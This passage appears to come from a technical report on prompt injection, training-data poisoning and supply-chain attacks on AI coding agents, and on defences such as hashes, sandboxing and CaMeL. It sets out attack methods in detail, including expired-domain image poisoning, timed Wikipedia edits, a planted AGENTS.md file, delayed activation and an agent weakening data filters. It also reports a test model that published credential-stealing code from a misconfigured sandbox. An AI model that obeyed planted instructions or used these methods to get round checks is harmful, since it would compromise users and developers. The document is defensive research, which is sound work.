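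None of the 36 cases involves training data, but the same method could work in a project that prepares it. An agent that maintains the data filters could add an exemption for one website. The three filters that Graf and colleagues tested passed only 5.5% of pages with planted comments, so an exemption from all three would let through about 18 times as many such pages from that site. A single website can hold the 250 documents that can be enough for a simple backdoor. The filters would still work on every other site, so a test on a general sample of pages would probably show no change.

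The agent could also change the address the pipeline downloads a dataset from. A hash check should catch this unless the agent can also update the recorded hash, in which case the attacker's file would match it. The developer could keep the hashes where the agent can't write and require a person to approve any change to them. To test the filters, a fixed set of known bad pages that includes some from every exempted site would be more informative than a general sample.

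Leaked access tokens would let the attacker bypass the agent. A change made with a maintainer's token looks like the maintainer's own work, and a provenance record that stores only the account name would attribute it to the maintainer.

### Persistence in text and persistence in weights

If a model trains on data that a hijacked agent let through, the attack ends up in the weights. The persistence stage of promptware instead stores the instructions as text and leaves the weights unchanged. Brodt and colleagues blur this distinction in a plain-language essay for the website Lawfare, where they write of material "incorporated into the AI's learning". Their paper more clearly describes promptware as manipulating a model while it is running, after training.

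The paper distinguishes two main forms of persistence. In the weaker form, the text sits in a document, email or calendar entry and acts only when the application retrieves it. In the stronger form, the text enters the application's long-term memory, such as ChatGPT's "memories" feature, and becomes part of every later conversation. In the paper's case-by-case listing, 17 of the 36 attacks had some form of persistence. Nine relied on retrieved documents, six on memory, one on a code repository and one on an open session.

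Whether a given question retrieves a poisoned document may be a matter of chance, but frequent use makes retrieval likely. If 5% of a user's questions bring up a poisoned document, the chance that at least one of 50 independent questions does so is 92% (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). Brodt and colleagues write that memory guarantees reactivation, which is true in the sense that the model will read the text again, but it may still not follow it.

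Malicious text stored in an agent's memory or documents is easier to remove than a backdoor in a model's weights. A person can read a memory entry and delete it, and a developer can search an archive for copies. But replacing the model, which removes a backdoor, leaves the stored text in place for the new model to read. Scanners for finished models examine only the model, so they can't find a poisoned memory entry. To find one, the developer needs to check what the agent writes to memory and record which outside document each entry came from.

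### Why checks miss promptware

Most published defences address the first two stages. Brodt and colleagues found seven kinds of defence against the final action, three against lateral movement, three against command and control, and none against reconnaissance. An attack that gets past the input classifier and the model's safety training may therefore meet few further checks.

Promptware is hard for input checks to detect, partly because it has no fixed signature. Antivirus software traditionally looks for a sequence of bytes shared by known copies of a malicious program, but an attacker can word the same instruction in countless ways. David C warns against lists of forbidden phrases for this reason. The cases include instructions hidden in an image, letters drawn out of other characters, and an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that used characters a model reads but most programs don't display.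 These invisible characters are the easiest to deal with, because a simple program can remove them before the model receives the text.

Checking what leaves the system helps more against attacks that have merely been reworded. A canary token is a unique fake entry placed among private data, and it triggers an alarm if it appears in outgoing text. In several attacks on office software, however, the model encoded the stolen data, which got it past such controls. Encoding could also hide a canary token from a search for its exact text. David C also recommends logging failed tool calls, since attackers usually need several tries to succeed. This won't reveal an attacker who practised on a private copy of the product.

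Some malicious instructions look legitimate. In the Trail of Bits demonstration, the agent received the issue as a task that the maintainer had assigned. TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* describes an instruction file disguised as ordinary engineering notes. A classifier strict enough to flag such text would also flag a lot of real documentation, which often includes commands to install or run things.

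It is better to check what the agent produces. A second model could receive only the visible part of the request and the proposed change, and judge whether the request calls for that change. Google's most effective defence in its tests on Gemini worked in much the same way. If somebody asks for a new button and the agent also edits the build process, the mismatch is easy to see, but it would be harder to see if the request were itself about the build process. A fixed rule requiring separate approval for any new software package or build change would cover those cases too, but it would cause more interruptions.

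A check can also approve something that changes afterwards. In the attack that gave remote control of ChatGPT, the memory entry only instructed the model to read a certain GitHub page and follow the instructions there. The attacker could change those instructions at any time, so scanning the memory entry for harmful commands would have found none. TechCentral's *Hackers are hiding malware behind AI agents that antivirus cannot see* quotes Sergey Lozhkin of the security company Kaspersky on the same problem with skills, add-ons that give an agent instructions for a task. A skill can look harmless when scanned and fetch its real instructions later.

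The developer can scan all fetched text when it arrives, as well as the file containing the instruction to fetch it. The developer can also restrict the agent to a list of approved sites, but attackers may be able to use those sites. Coding agents need GitHub, which is where the ChatGPT attack kept its instructions. In a 2025 attack on Salesforce's agents, researchers paid $5 for an expired domain that was still on the approved list. Dmitry Galov, also of Kaspersky, recommends behavioural analysis, which monitors what a program does and can catch malicious code as it runs. It would not help if the agent leaked data through its normal tools without running new code.

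The hidden text in *Copilot or Coconspirator* exploited a similar gap between what the maintainer checked and what the agent later read. The software could close this gap by recording a hash of the text on the maintainer's screen and refusing to start the agent if the text the agent was about to read had a different hash.

Delayed activation defeats checks that cover only the moment when the agent reads the injected text. Some agents fix their whole plan from the user's request before opening anything untrusted, so an injected instruction cannot add a step. In the calendar invitation attack, the attacker got around this with an instruction to act only after a later reply from the user. That reply started a new plan, which the assistant made with the attacker's instruction already in the conversation. A tester who ended the conversation after the summary of the day's meetings would have recorded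 a pass.

Tests should therefore continue for several ordinary turns after the agent has read untrusted content. Once deployed, the software could keep track of which text came from outside and ask the user before taking any action that depends on it. Someone who had only asked about meetings and then thanked the assistant would probably be surprised to be asked whether it should start a video call.

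Finally, an attack may consist of steps that are each harmless on their own. The programmer Simon Willison pointed out that an agent can leak data only if it reads untrusted content, has access to private data and can communicate externally. In a 2025 attack on Comet, Perplexity's AI browser, instructions in a GitHub issue led the agent to take information from the user's Gmail account and send out phishing messages. Users ask such an agent to read issues, open mailboxes and send messages, so a check that examines each action separately is unlikely to flag any of them.

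A check that tracks the whole session could block outgoing messages once the agent has read both private data and text from a stranger. This would probably have stopped the attack on Comet, and it doesn't depend on the attacker's wording. But a coding agent meets all three of Willison's conditions in its normal work, such as when it reads a stranger's bug report, looks through private code and posts a reply. The check would block every such reply, so the developer would have to exempt these tasks or remove one of the three abilities.

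## Field evidence: scans of public sources and reported incidents

Researchers staged many of the attacks in the case analyses. Scans of public datasets and marketplaces show how many openings a real attacker could use, and sometimes reveal attacks already in place. Incident reports describe how some real attacks unfolded.

### Expired domains in image datasets

Many large image datasets are lists of links with captions, because storage costs, privacy or copyright keep the publisher from distributing the images. An attacker can therefore buy an expired domain that appears in the list and replace the images there.

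Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, measured how much of ten web-scale image datasets an attacker could take over by buying expired domains. They looked up every domain from two locations in May 2022 and again in August, and counted a domain as expired if all four lookups failed. They then checked which of those were for sale. At July 2023 prices, an attacker could have bought control of at least 0.01% of the images in each dataset for less than $60 a year. In LAION-400M, which lists 408 million images, that is about 41,000 images.

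The table shows some of these datasets, along with OBELISC, which appeared after the first version of the paper.

| Dataset | Released | Images on expired domains | Share an attacker could buy for $1,000 | Hashes of the images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 6.48% | at least 0.32% | Yes |
| Conceptual Captions 3M | 2018 | 1.04% | at least 0.08% | Added after the researchers' warning |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 0.71% | at least 0.05% | Added after the researchers' warning |
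| COYO-700M | 2022 | 1.51% | at least 0.10% | Only a kind that tolerates small changes |
| OBELISC | 2023 | 0.09% | at least 0.01% | No |

Older datasets tend to have more expired domains, but new ones have some too. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on the day of its release about 0.1% of its images were already on expired domains that an attacker could have bought for less than $1,000.

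An attacker gains nothing unless people are still downloading the dataset. To measure this, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains from each dataset and logged the requests that arrived, without serving any images. To exclude ordinary web crawlers, they counted a visitor only if it requested at least 90% of the dataset's images on their domains and at least half of its requests to those domains were for that dataset. Over six months they recorded more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

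They also replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total, in their own copy of LAION-400M, left the captions unchanged, and trained a model that matches images to text. The model misclassified a chosen picture as intended 60% of the time. Attacks meant to make a safety filter wrongly flag a picture as unsafe succeeded more than 90% of the time. The $60 budget would buy about 40 times as many images, but these attacks needed images with suitable captions, which the researchers picked from domains costing up to $1,000 in total.

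Carlini and colleagues then looked for signs that somebody had already used this method by searching for domains that had changed owner and now served different images. In Conceptual Captions 3M, they found one such domain among those with more than ten images, and its new owner was only showing advertisements. They found no malicious domains in LAION-400M.

The LAION result is weaker evidence than it may seem. By August 2022, about 183 million of its images, spread over 4.2 million domains, differed from the originals, and the researchers examined a sample of a few thousand domains. They had not kept the original images, so they compared numerical summaries of the content, and an attacker could have made changes too subtle to detect this way. They could also easily have missed an attack on a few hundred images among so many harmless changes.

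### What hashes fixed, and what they cost

After the researchers' warning, the maintainers of six datasets, including LAION-400M, published cryptographic hashes of the images. The researchers also added an optional check of these hashes to img2dataset, the download tool that made about three-quarters of the requests they had logged. When turned on, the check rejects any image in these datasets that an attacker has since replaced.

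The hash check also rejects many harmless images. Of the 3.3 million images in the original Conceptual Captions 3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their hashes. Websites often resize or recompress images, which changes their hashes. If nearly all the changes were harmless, the check's false positive rate is about 62%. A developer who needs as much data as possible therefore has a strong reason to switch it off.

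A perceptual hash, like the one in COYO-700M, stays the same when someone resizes an image slightly. Checking images against it would keep more of the harmless ones, but an attacker can design a poisoned image with the same perceptual hash as the original, which is in effect an adversarial example against the check.

People who download a dataset may not check its published hashes. PubFig and FaceScrub, two older face datasets, already had hashes, but Carlini and colleagues found only one script that could check them among the six most popular download scripts for each dataset. Three large datasets released after the first version of the paper had no hashes. Hashes help less with a general web crawl, because there is no trusted original to compare a page with.

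### Timed edits to Wikipedia

Wikipedia's volunteers usually reverse malicious edits within minutes. But training datasets use periodic snapshots of the encyclopedia, and an edit that is visible when a snapshot is taken stays in that snapshot permanently. Carlini and colleagues found that the snapshot software goes through English articles in a predictable order, so they could estimate when it would reach a given article, usually to within about 30 minutes.

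Without editing Wikipedia, they estimated that 6.5% of well-timed malicious edits would end up in the snapshot. They used 18 months of edit history to measure how long reversed edits had stayed up, and about 32% had lasted more than an hour. They combined these durations with the uncertainty in their predictions, assuming the worst case for the attacker.

The estimate leaves out limits on editing speed and bans on suspicious accounts, and these would probably prevent an attack on a large share of Wikipedia. But a backdoor may not require a large share. At a 6.5% success rate, an attacker would need about 3,850 edits to get 250 poisoned articles into a snapshot. That many edits would still be conspicuous, and volunteers would presumably remove the kind of gibberish Souly and colleagues used faster than they remove an average bad edit. Fluent false statements in rarely visited articles would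 be a more realistic threat.

Wikipedias in other languages are often easier to attack, since smaller ones take less time to copy and the timing is more predictable. Carlini and colleagues analysed 35 of them and found that 22 were more vulnerable than the English one. Estimated attack success rates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%.

Changing the schedule would help more than a better content filter. If the snapshot software visited articles in random order over 24 hours, an attacker would not know when to edit them. Alternatively, Wikipedia could hold each snapshot for a day and apply the corrections that trusted editors make in that time. The researchers estimate that extending the review window from five minutes to a day would increase the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%. They reported the weakness to researchers at the Wikimedia Foundation, who acknowledged it.

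### Malicious add-ons for agents

Scanners have found real attacks in marketplaces for agent skills. Koi Security audited 2,857 skills on ClawHub, a marketplace for the AI agent OpenClaw, and found that 341 were malicious, according to the news site Intelligibberish's *341 Malicious Skills Found on ClawHub* (2026). The malicious skills were designed to steal passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and the keys that programs use to access online services.

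The 341 skills were 12% of those audited, but a single attacker had published 335 of them. Without that campaign, the figure would be 6 in 2,522, or about 0.2%. The 12% figure is relevant to someone installing skills at random on the day of the audit, but it is a poor guide to how many attackers there are or what the marketplace will look like after the campaign is removed.

*Technical Report* (2026) scanned a historical copy of ClawHub and the 100 most used skills on another site. People then examined the flagged skills and confirmed 76 as highly malicious, counting all versions of a skill as one. This review removed false positives but didn't cover skills the scanner missed, so 76 is a minimum.

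Two scanners can also disagree about most of the skills that one of them flags. Oathe's *we audited 1620 ai agent skills* reports that 88 of 1,620 skills from the OpenClaw ecosystem contained threats and that another scanner, Clawdex, missed 91% of them. One of Oathe's examples, though, is a skill that tells the agent to pretend to be a real girl. That skill might make an agent useless for work, but a scanner designed to find malware could reasonably ignore it. The 91% therefore partly reflects a disagreement about what counts as a threat, and Oathe made the comparison itself.

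### Ox Security's scan of 542,207 components

The largest of these scans covers ordinary software as well as add-ons for agents. Between July and October 2026, Ox Security analysed 542,207 open-source components from four sources. Infosecurity Magazine lists these as npm and PyPI, the main public libraries of JavaScript and Python packages, plus agent skills and MCP servers. An MCP server is a program that offers tools to AI agents through a shared standard, the Model Context Protocol. The agent's model reads the server's text description of each tool. An attacker can put instructions in that description, a technique security researchers call tool poisoning.

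Of the MCP servers that Ox flagged, 22% contained prompt injection or tool poisoning, and 16% ran code on installation or loading. Of the flagged agent skills, 26% contained prompt injection or tool poisoning, none ran code on installation or loading, and 44% contained instructions for the agent to send data elsewhere.

These percentages are shares of the flagged items, not of all 542,207 components. If Ox had flagged 1% of all MCP servers, 22% of those would be about one server in 450. If it had flagged 10%, it would be one in 45. Ox sells security products, and the shares depend on how accurate its scanner is, because items flagged by mistake count the same as real attacks. The comparison between types of component is more informative than any single percentage, because it suggests that a scanner looking only for suspicious code would miss much of the malicious material in agent skills.

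The most important finding for automated checks is that 82% of the packages were already malicious in the first version Ox observed. Many tools look for attacks by comparing a new version of a package with the previous one. This works when an attacker takes over a trusted project, because the malicious code shows up as a change, but a project that was malicious from the beginning has no clean version to compare with. On Ox's figures, such a comparison could have helped with at most 18% of these cases. The real share may be somewhat higher, because some packages may have had clean versions before July that Ox did not see.

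Ox also found that 67% ran on servers controlled by their publishers. A user can't inspect the code on such a server or tell when it changes, but could save the tool descriptions the server sends and check them for changes. This would detect some injected instructions, but not a server that keeps the same descriptions and starts copying the data it receives.

Knowing who published a component would help with some of these problems, but Ox could identify a source owner for only 70% of MCP servers, compared with 93% of npm packages. An October 2026 incident involving an extension under Anthropic's name illustrates that even a known owner offers limited assurance.

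### The AGENTS.md file in a Downloads folder

The case analysis included an instruction file disguised as engineering notes. Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable*, published on 22 October 2026, reports that the company found this file in a customer's Downloads folder. It was an AGENTS.md file, which developers put in a project folder to guide coding agents and which OpenAI's coding agent Codex reads when it starts. The file contained an instruction to install function-color, a malicious npm package. Forever's software stopped the installation before any of the package's code ran.

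The attack had got past several other safeguards. Operating systems ask for the user's approval before running a downloaded program, but this was a text file. Codex follows an AGENTS.md file only in a trusted folder, but Downloads becomes trusted once the user has worked there. The model can also refuse an instruction. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* reports that Codex refuses a short request to install a package, but that the planted file's length and mundane tone helped it get through.

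Forever's software caught the attack because function-color was already known to be malicious. The campaign behind the package went unnoticed for about two years before researchers documented it, so a check against known packages would have missed the same file for most of that time. An attacker who used a new package might still get past such a check.

In Forever's tests, Codex carried out the attack in more than 90% of attempts. Most attempts used a harmless program in place of the malicious package, which the researchers ran only once, on an isolated virtual machine. They also wrote a different file to attack Anthropic's Claude Code, because the original was aimed at Codex. They used this file to try to make the agent send its requests through a server they controlled, which would expose the user's login token. This worked about 50% of the time. In about a fifth of tests, they could also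 run their own code within the same session.

The two main rates don't compare the products fairly. The Codex test used an attacker's file, while the Claude Code test used one the researchers had designed for that agent, and the two attacks had different goals. Forever did find Claude Code much harder to fool. But 50% is still a high success rate for an attack that can take over an account, and a criminal who worked on it longer might do better.

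Nobody knows how the file reached the customer's computer. Forever demonstrated that a web page could save such a file without a click, but not that this is what happened. The security engineer Marc David (2026) notes in *AGENTS.md in Downloads* that the news site BleepingComputer tried Forever's demonstration page in several browsers. Chrome, Edge and Firefox saved the file without asking but showed a download notification, while Brave asked for approval. Once the file is saved, nothing else can happen until the user starts an agent in the Downloads folder.

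It is also unclear what harm the package would have done. David reports that the file used a macOS program to start the installation, but the campaign behind function-color delivers malware to Windows computers. Installing the package on a Mac might have had little effect, although the same instructions could just as easily have named a different package.

Forever's estimates of how many people are at risk need some caution. The company says about half of its customers run a coding agent in the Downloads folder. The same article says half of the companies it measured had employees using such agents at all. If both figures describe the same companies, nearly every company with a coding agent has someone who runs it in Downloads. That may be true of large companies, where one such employee is enough for the company to be counted, but it doesn't mean half of all users run agents there. David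 could not verify the figures independently.

This attack was promptware because it depended on a model reading text and using the agent's permissions. The file also contained instructions for Codex to change its own settings. That change would have made later sessions run the attacker's command in any folder. In Brodt and colleagues' terms, the change provides persistence, and the package would then have continued the attack as conventional malware.

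Forever argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to fix, since the agents are supposed to follow a project's instruction file. This seems too strong. An agent could ask the user before following an instruction file it hasn't seen before, or never treat Downloads as trusted. Neither change would stop every attack, but both would address what is unusual about this one, which is that a website may be able to write to the folder.

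Attackers can also use files in a project folder to target a developer without involving a model. Google Cloud describes a malicious configuration file that a code editor reads when someone opens the folder. The file made the computer download and run code while hiding what it was doing. VirusTotal Code Insight, a Google service that describes what a suspicious file would do, flagged it automatically, and an analyst confirmed it was malicious. This was an ordinary software attack, though it used much the same entry point as a planted AGENTS.md file.

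### The malicious Claude Code extension

On 29 October 2026, a week after Forever's article, an altered version of the extension for Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, appeared in the marketplace of the code editor Cursor. It carried conventional malware. According to Cursor's *Security notice*, the extension was available for about 11 hours and affected at most 5,000 users. The Japanese edition of the notice, *セキュリティに関するお知らせ*, lists two malicious version numbers, while the English edition lists one.

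The extension tried to give the attacker lasting remote access to the computer. OpenSourceMalware's *Trojanized Claude Code Extension Plants an SSH Backdoor* (2026) found 66 lines of malicious code at the start of one file, with the rest of the extension unchanged. The code ran as soon as the editor loaded the file, without Claude or any other model having to read an instruction. It was therefore not promptware, and a defence against prompt injection would not have stopped it.

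This attack still matters for AI development pipelines because model developers' computers often hold valuable credentials. As Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026) explains, the malware sent the attacker the names of up to 40 settings that appeared to contain passwords or access keys. It did not send their values, but the names would have shown the attacker which computers to break into first.

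*В расширение Claude Code для Cursor внедрили троян для удалённого доступа* (2026) reports that the compromised Claude Code extension for Cursor appeared under Anthropic's verified account, so checking the publisher's name would not have helped. It credits the security company Phorion with first noticing suspicious activity on users' machines. Hall (2026) describes Phorion's findings in *Official Claude Code Extension Compromise*. Phorion sells software that monitors what programs do on a computer, so its check caught the attack after people had installed the extension.

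Comparing versions could have caught the altered extension earlier because, unlike most of the components in Ox's figures, it had a long history of clean releases. A marketplace that required each package to match a build signed by Anthropic would have rejected the altered one. An ordinary comparison with the previous release might have been less reliable, since 66 new lines could be hard to spot if a legitimate update had also changed much of the file.

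The attack was less successful than its reach suggests. Cursor says the attempt to open remote access would have failed in all but highly unusual circumstances because of errors in the malicious code. Turning on remote login also required administrator rights, which the extension usually lacked. But Help Net Security reports that Phorion's chief executive, Calum Hall, warned that the backdoor would be ready to use on any Mac where remote login was already on or where the user turned it on later. Nobody has published how many computers the attacker had working access to.

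Removing the extension did not necessarily end the problem, because the malware had installed separate programs that kept trying to connect and had added the attacker's key to the list of keys the computer accepted for login. Cursor took the malicious version down, worked with a hosting company to shut off the attacker's server, and advised affected users to replace their credentials.

Accounts differ on how the package got into the marketplace. OpenSourceMalware and Help Net Security say it was also on Open VSX, an independent marketplace that several code editors use, while Hall and Cursor place it on Cursor's own. OpenSourceMalware did not know whether somebody had compromised the publisher's account or another part of the publishing process. Mynavi News' *Claude Codeを装う悪意ある拡張機能がCursorで配布、SSHバックドア設置を試みる* (2026) reports that Anthropic told Microsoft its systems had not been breached, and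 that nobody had confirmed malicious copies on Microsoft's marketplace or npm. Cursor replaced its own keys and rebuilt its marketplace. These steps would fit a break-in at Cursor, but they are also sensible precautions when the cause is unknown.

### Why poisoned models rarely make the news

Evidence that someone has published poisoned data is much easier to find than evidence that the data changed a model. Opponents of AI publish faulty code, and most of it got through the filters tested in *Anti-AI in the Wild*. That code could enter a training corpus, but this doesn't establish that any released model writes worse code as a result.

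A chatbot may repeat a planted claim without having learned it in training. Many chatbots search the web while answering, so the claim may come from a page the chatbot has just read. In that case the weights are unaffected, and blocking the page should solve the problem. A researcher can start to distinguish the two cases by asking the same questions with web access switched off. If the claim still appears, the model probably learned it in training, though possibly from a source other than the planted pages. The most convincing test would compare the model with one trained on the same data without those pages, but usually only the developer can do this.

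In 2023, Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack that had poisoned a web-scale dataset, and Semgrep's later statement about open-source models was similar. How much comfort to take from such statements depends on how likely an attack is to come to light. If each attack has an independent probability q of somebody noticing and reporting it, then n attacks produce no reports with probability

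(1 − q)ⁿ

If each attack had a 50% chance of becoming public, five attacks would all stay hidden only about 3% of the time, so an absence of reports would be good evidence that attacks are rare. If that chance were 1%, even 50 attacks would all stay hidden about 61% of the time.

For backdoors, q is probably low. Someone who accidentally triggers the harmful behaviour may take it for an ordinary mistake. A poisoned web page can change or disappear after the crawler has copied it. A developer that does find something may prefer not to tell its customers, and outsiders usually can't inspect the training data. Conventional malware leaves clearer traces, such as new files and unexpected network connections, but the campaign behind function-color still stayed hidden for about two years.

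There is also reason to think that real poisoning attacks are uncommon. An attacker can use a developer's stolen credentials the same day, but may have to wait a year for a model to learn from poisoned web pages, without knowing whether the pages will survive filtering or whether the victim will ever use the model. Most criminals would presumably choose to steal credentials. A government or a group with a political cause might be more patient, and could be satisfied with slightly changing the answers many people get, which would be especially hard to trace.

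## Tests of designs that limit damage when a check fails

A detector has to recognise an attack, so a new kind of attack may get past it. Other measures confirm that a file is the one somebody reviewed, or restrict what an agent can do whatever it has read, and neither kind depends on recognising an attack. These measures need testing too, because vendors sometimes implement them incorrectly.

### Hashes, signatures and provenance records

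Suppose a provider publishes a dataset of 50,000 code examples, 250 of them poisoned, along with the file's hash. If a developer later downloads the file and gets the same hash, they have the file the provider published, because nobody knows a practical way to make an altered file that matches a modern hash. The check doesn't catch the 250 poisoned examples because they were already in the file when it was published.

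An attacker who takes over the provider's website could replace both the file and its hash. If the provider also digitally signs the file with a secret key, ideally one stored on another machine, the attacker has to steal that key or get the provider to sign a malicious file. A valid signature shows which key signed the file, but not whether the key's owner checked the contents.

A provenance record can also link each file to the files it came from. For example, it might show which web crawl and which version of the filters produced a training set, and that the developer trained two models on that set. If someone later finds poison in the crawl that every filter missed, the developer can use the record to identify which two models to withdraw.

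Government agencies recommend these measures in *AI Data Security* (2025), joint guidance from the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI, and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. According to ADMIN Magazine's *NSA Releases New Guidance for AI Data Security*, it sets out ten steps and covers risks from the data supply chain, deliberately poisoned data, and drift, which is a change in data over time that can make a model less accurate without any attacker. CDO Magazine's *NSA Releases AI Data Security Guidelines for Defense and Critical Systems* (2025) lists signatures for trusted revisions, provenance tracking and secure infrastructure among the main recommendations. The guidance is expert advice and does not measure how many attacks the steps would prevent.

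### Plugin4Shell

A hash offers no protection unless the software checks the file it received against that hash. On 17 September 2026 the security company AIR disclosed such a failure in four coding agents: Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI. All four install plugins from marketplaces, which "pin" a plugin after review by recording the hash that identifies the reviewed version in Git, the system most developers use to track code changes. The agent should then install only that version.

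AIR's *Plugin4Shell* reports that the agents requested the pinned version but never verified that they had received it. Anyone who controlled a plugin's repository could deliver different code by exploiting an ambiguity in how Git interprets names, and the agent would still report that it had installed the reviewed version. Claude Code and Codex update plugins automatically by default, so an attack could reach people who had installed a harmless plugin months earlier and done nothing since.

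*Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) explains that the fix is a single line of code. After fetching the plugin, the agent checks which version is in the folder and stops if it doesn't match the pinned version.

According to Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026), AIR found the flaw in May and told the vendors in June. Anthropic and OpenAI fixed it, but as of 21 September Microsoft had not released a fix for Copilot, and Google was retiring Gemini CLI rather than repairing it. IlSoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI* reports GitHub's reply that its site already blocks the misleading names the attack relies on. AIR's researchers object that Copilot also accepts plugins hosted elsewhere. AIR, which sells a plugin marketplace and filter, acknowledges that no marketplace can fully solve the problem, because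 the missing check belongs in the agent.

Even a correctly checked pin only prevents someone from swapping a component after it is pinned. It would not have protected users from the components in Ox Security's scan that were malicious from the first version. It also stops protecting users when the marketplace moves the pin to a new version, unless somebody reviews that version as carefully as the old one.

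### Least privilege and sandboxing

Least privilege means giving a program only the permissions its task requires. A coding agent that maintains data filters needs to edit the filter code and run tests, but not to change the recorded hashes, publish models or read the company's passwords. An attacker who takes over the agent through an injected instruction gets only the agent's permissions. A sandbox enforces such limits by running the agent in an isolated environment with restricted access to files and the network.

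Neither measure depends on the attacker's wording, but both depend on software that can have flaws. At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, Novee Security presented three flaws in Claude Code and one each in Gemini CLI and Codex. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、Google、OpenAIのコーディングエージェントに重大な脆弱性 認証情報窃取などの恐れ* (2026) explains that the flaws were in the software around the models, which manages permissions and runs commands. The Codex flaw let an attacker rewrite AGENTS.md, the agent's instruction file, because of a mistake in how the software marked files as read-only. The Gemini CLI flaw could have let an attacker alter that program's source code and pass the changes on to its users. The vendors fixed all five flaws before Novee presented them.

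A sandbox can also fail because someone set it up wrongly. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) describes an Anthropic cybersecurity test in which a model that was supposed to be isolated could reach the real internet. The model published a Python package containing code to steal credentials, apparently still treating its environment as a simulation. The package ran on 15 real systems within about an hour. A developer can test for this mistake by trying to reach an outside server from inside the sandbox before starting the agent.

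Mynavi News also relays advice to separate the stages of an automated workflow, so that no two stages can write to the same folder, and to treat files from one stage as untrusted in the next. In a data pipeline, this would prevent the agent that edits the filters from changing the filtered data directly. The agent could still weaken the filters, because it needs permission to edit them.

### Human approval

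A developer can require a person to approve risky actions. This works only if the person sees what the action will do and has a real chance to refuse it. Recent tests found both conditions missing in popular coding tools.

ITPro's *Flaws in some of the most popular AI coding tools* describes how the security company Wiz used links (files that redirect to other files) to mislead people about what they were approving. In one test, Claude Code identified a file as a link to its own settings in its internal reasoning, but the approval prompt mentioned only an ordinary project file. Anthropic did not accept this as a vulnerability, because the user had trusted the folder and approved the edit, but current versions of Claude Code look up where a link leads. Windsurf, another coding tool, wrote its changes to disk before the accept and reject buttons appeared, so users could only undo damage. Amazon,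 Cursor and Google fixed their products.

The security company Adversa AI found that Claude Code, Gemini CLI and the command-line tools for Cursor and Copilot all ask whether the user trusts a new project, with "yes" already selected. Pressing Enter can be enough to start a malicious program listed in the project's settings. According to Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools* (2026), an earlier Claude Code prompt warned that the project could run code and offered to trust the folder without starting such programs, but Anthropic removed that option. Claude Code shows no prompt when it runs on a build server.

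Even an accurate approval prompt becomes less useful if it appears too often. Suppose an agent asks for approval 50 times a day, and one request in 5,000 is malicious. The user will see a malicious request about once in 100 working days, after approving thousands of harmless ones. Security researchers call the resulting inattention approval fatigue. Few published studies seem to measure how quickly it sets in among users of coding agents, so it is unclear how many prompts a day are too many.

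Vendors have tried to reduce approval prompts by letting a model approve actions it classifies as safe, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn* reports that hidden instructions in a project led these automatic approval modes in Claude Code and Codex to misjudge harmful commands. A tight sandbox is a safer way to reduce prompts, because an agent can edit and test code freely inside it and needs a person's approval only when a change is about to leave.

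### Fixing the plan first

Plan-then-execute designs fix the agent's steps before it opens anything untrusted. Delayed attacks can get around this, as the calendar invitation attack did. Brodt and colleagues point out that untrusted content may also influence what goes into the planned steps, such as the text of a message.

In 2023, Simon Willison proposed a stricter separation using two language models. A privileged model plans and uses tools but never reads untrusted content. A quarantined model reads that content but has no tools, so a malicious instruction in the content can only change the text the quarantined model returns.

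CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, builds on this idea and adds a record of where each value came from. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025), Willison welcomed it after what he considered two and a half years of alarmingly little progress. It works roughly as follows when a user asks an assistant to send Monday's meeting notes to the address Bob gives in them:

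1. The privileged model writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program finds the notes, has the quarantined model extract Bob's address, and sends the notes to that address.
2. An interpreter, the software that runs the program, fetches the notes. It labels them with their source and with who may read them.
3. The quarantined model extracts an address. The interpreter gives the address the labels of the notes, since it came from them.
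4. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks the labels against a security policy. The policy might allow private notes to go only to people who already have access to them. If the address belongs to someone else, the interpreter blocks the email or asks the user.

An attacker who tampers with the notes might add an instruction to delete all files. This has no effect, because the program contains no step that deletes anything. If the attacker replaces Bob's address with their own, the program stays the same but would send the notes to the attacker, and the policy blocks that. If the attacker changes only the date of the next meeting, the program and the policy both work as intended, and Bob receives the wrong date.

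*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls CaMeL's main guarantee control-flow integrity, which means that the agent's tool calls must follow a plan that depends only on the user's request and other trusted information. Untrusted data can affect which of the plan's existing branches the agent takes but can't add new ones. The policies are a second layer, which restricts the values that reach each tool.

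### How CaMeL performs on AgentDojo

AgentDojo is a standard test of whether agents can resist prompt injection and still do useful work. *AgentDojo* (2024) introduced it with 97 tasks and 629 security tests. According to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), it now has more than 900 pairings of a harmless task and an attack, in four simulated settings: office work, banking, travel and the messaging service Slack. Software checks the final state of the simulation, such as whether money has left the account, so the score doesn't depend on a language model.

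Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, ran CaMeL on the 16 banking tasks with its policies switched off and on, and compared it with their own agent, Randori. They used nine attacks and repeated each test three times. The table counts only the attack runs that finished.

| System | Model | Tasks completed without an attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, policies off | GPT-5.2 | 66.7% | 1 of 240 |
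| CaMeL, policies off | MiMo-v2.5 | 70.8% | 4 of 382 |
| CaMeL, policies on | GPT-5.2 | 37.5% | 0 of 231 |
| CaMeL, policies on | MiMo-v2.5 | 37.5% | 0 of 357 |
| Randori | GPT-5.2 | 75.0% | 2 of 432 |
| Randori | MiMo-v2.5 | 64.6% | 0 of 432 |

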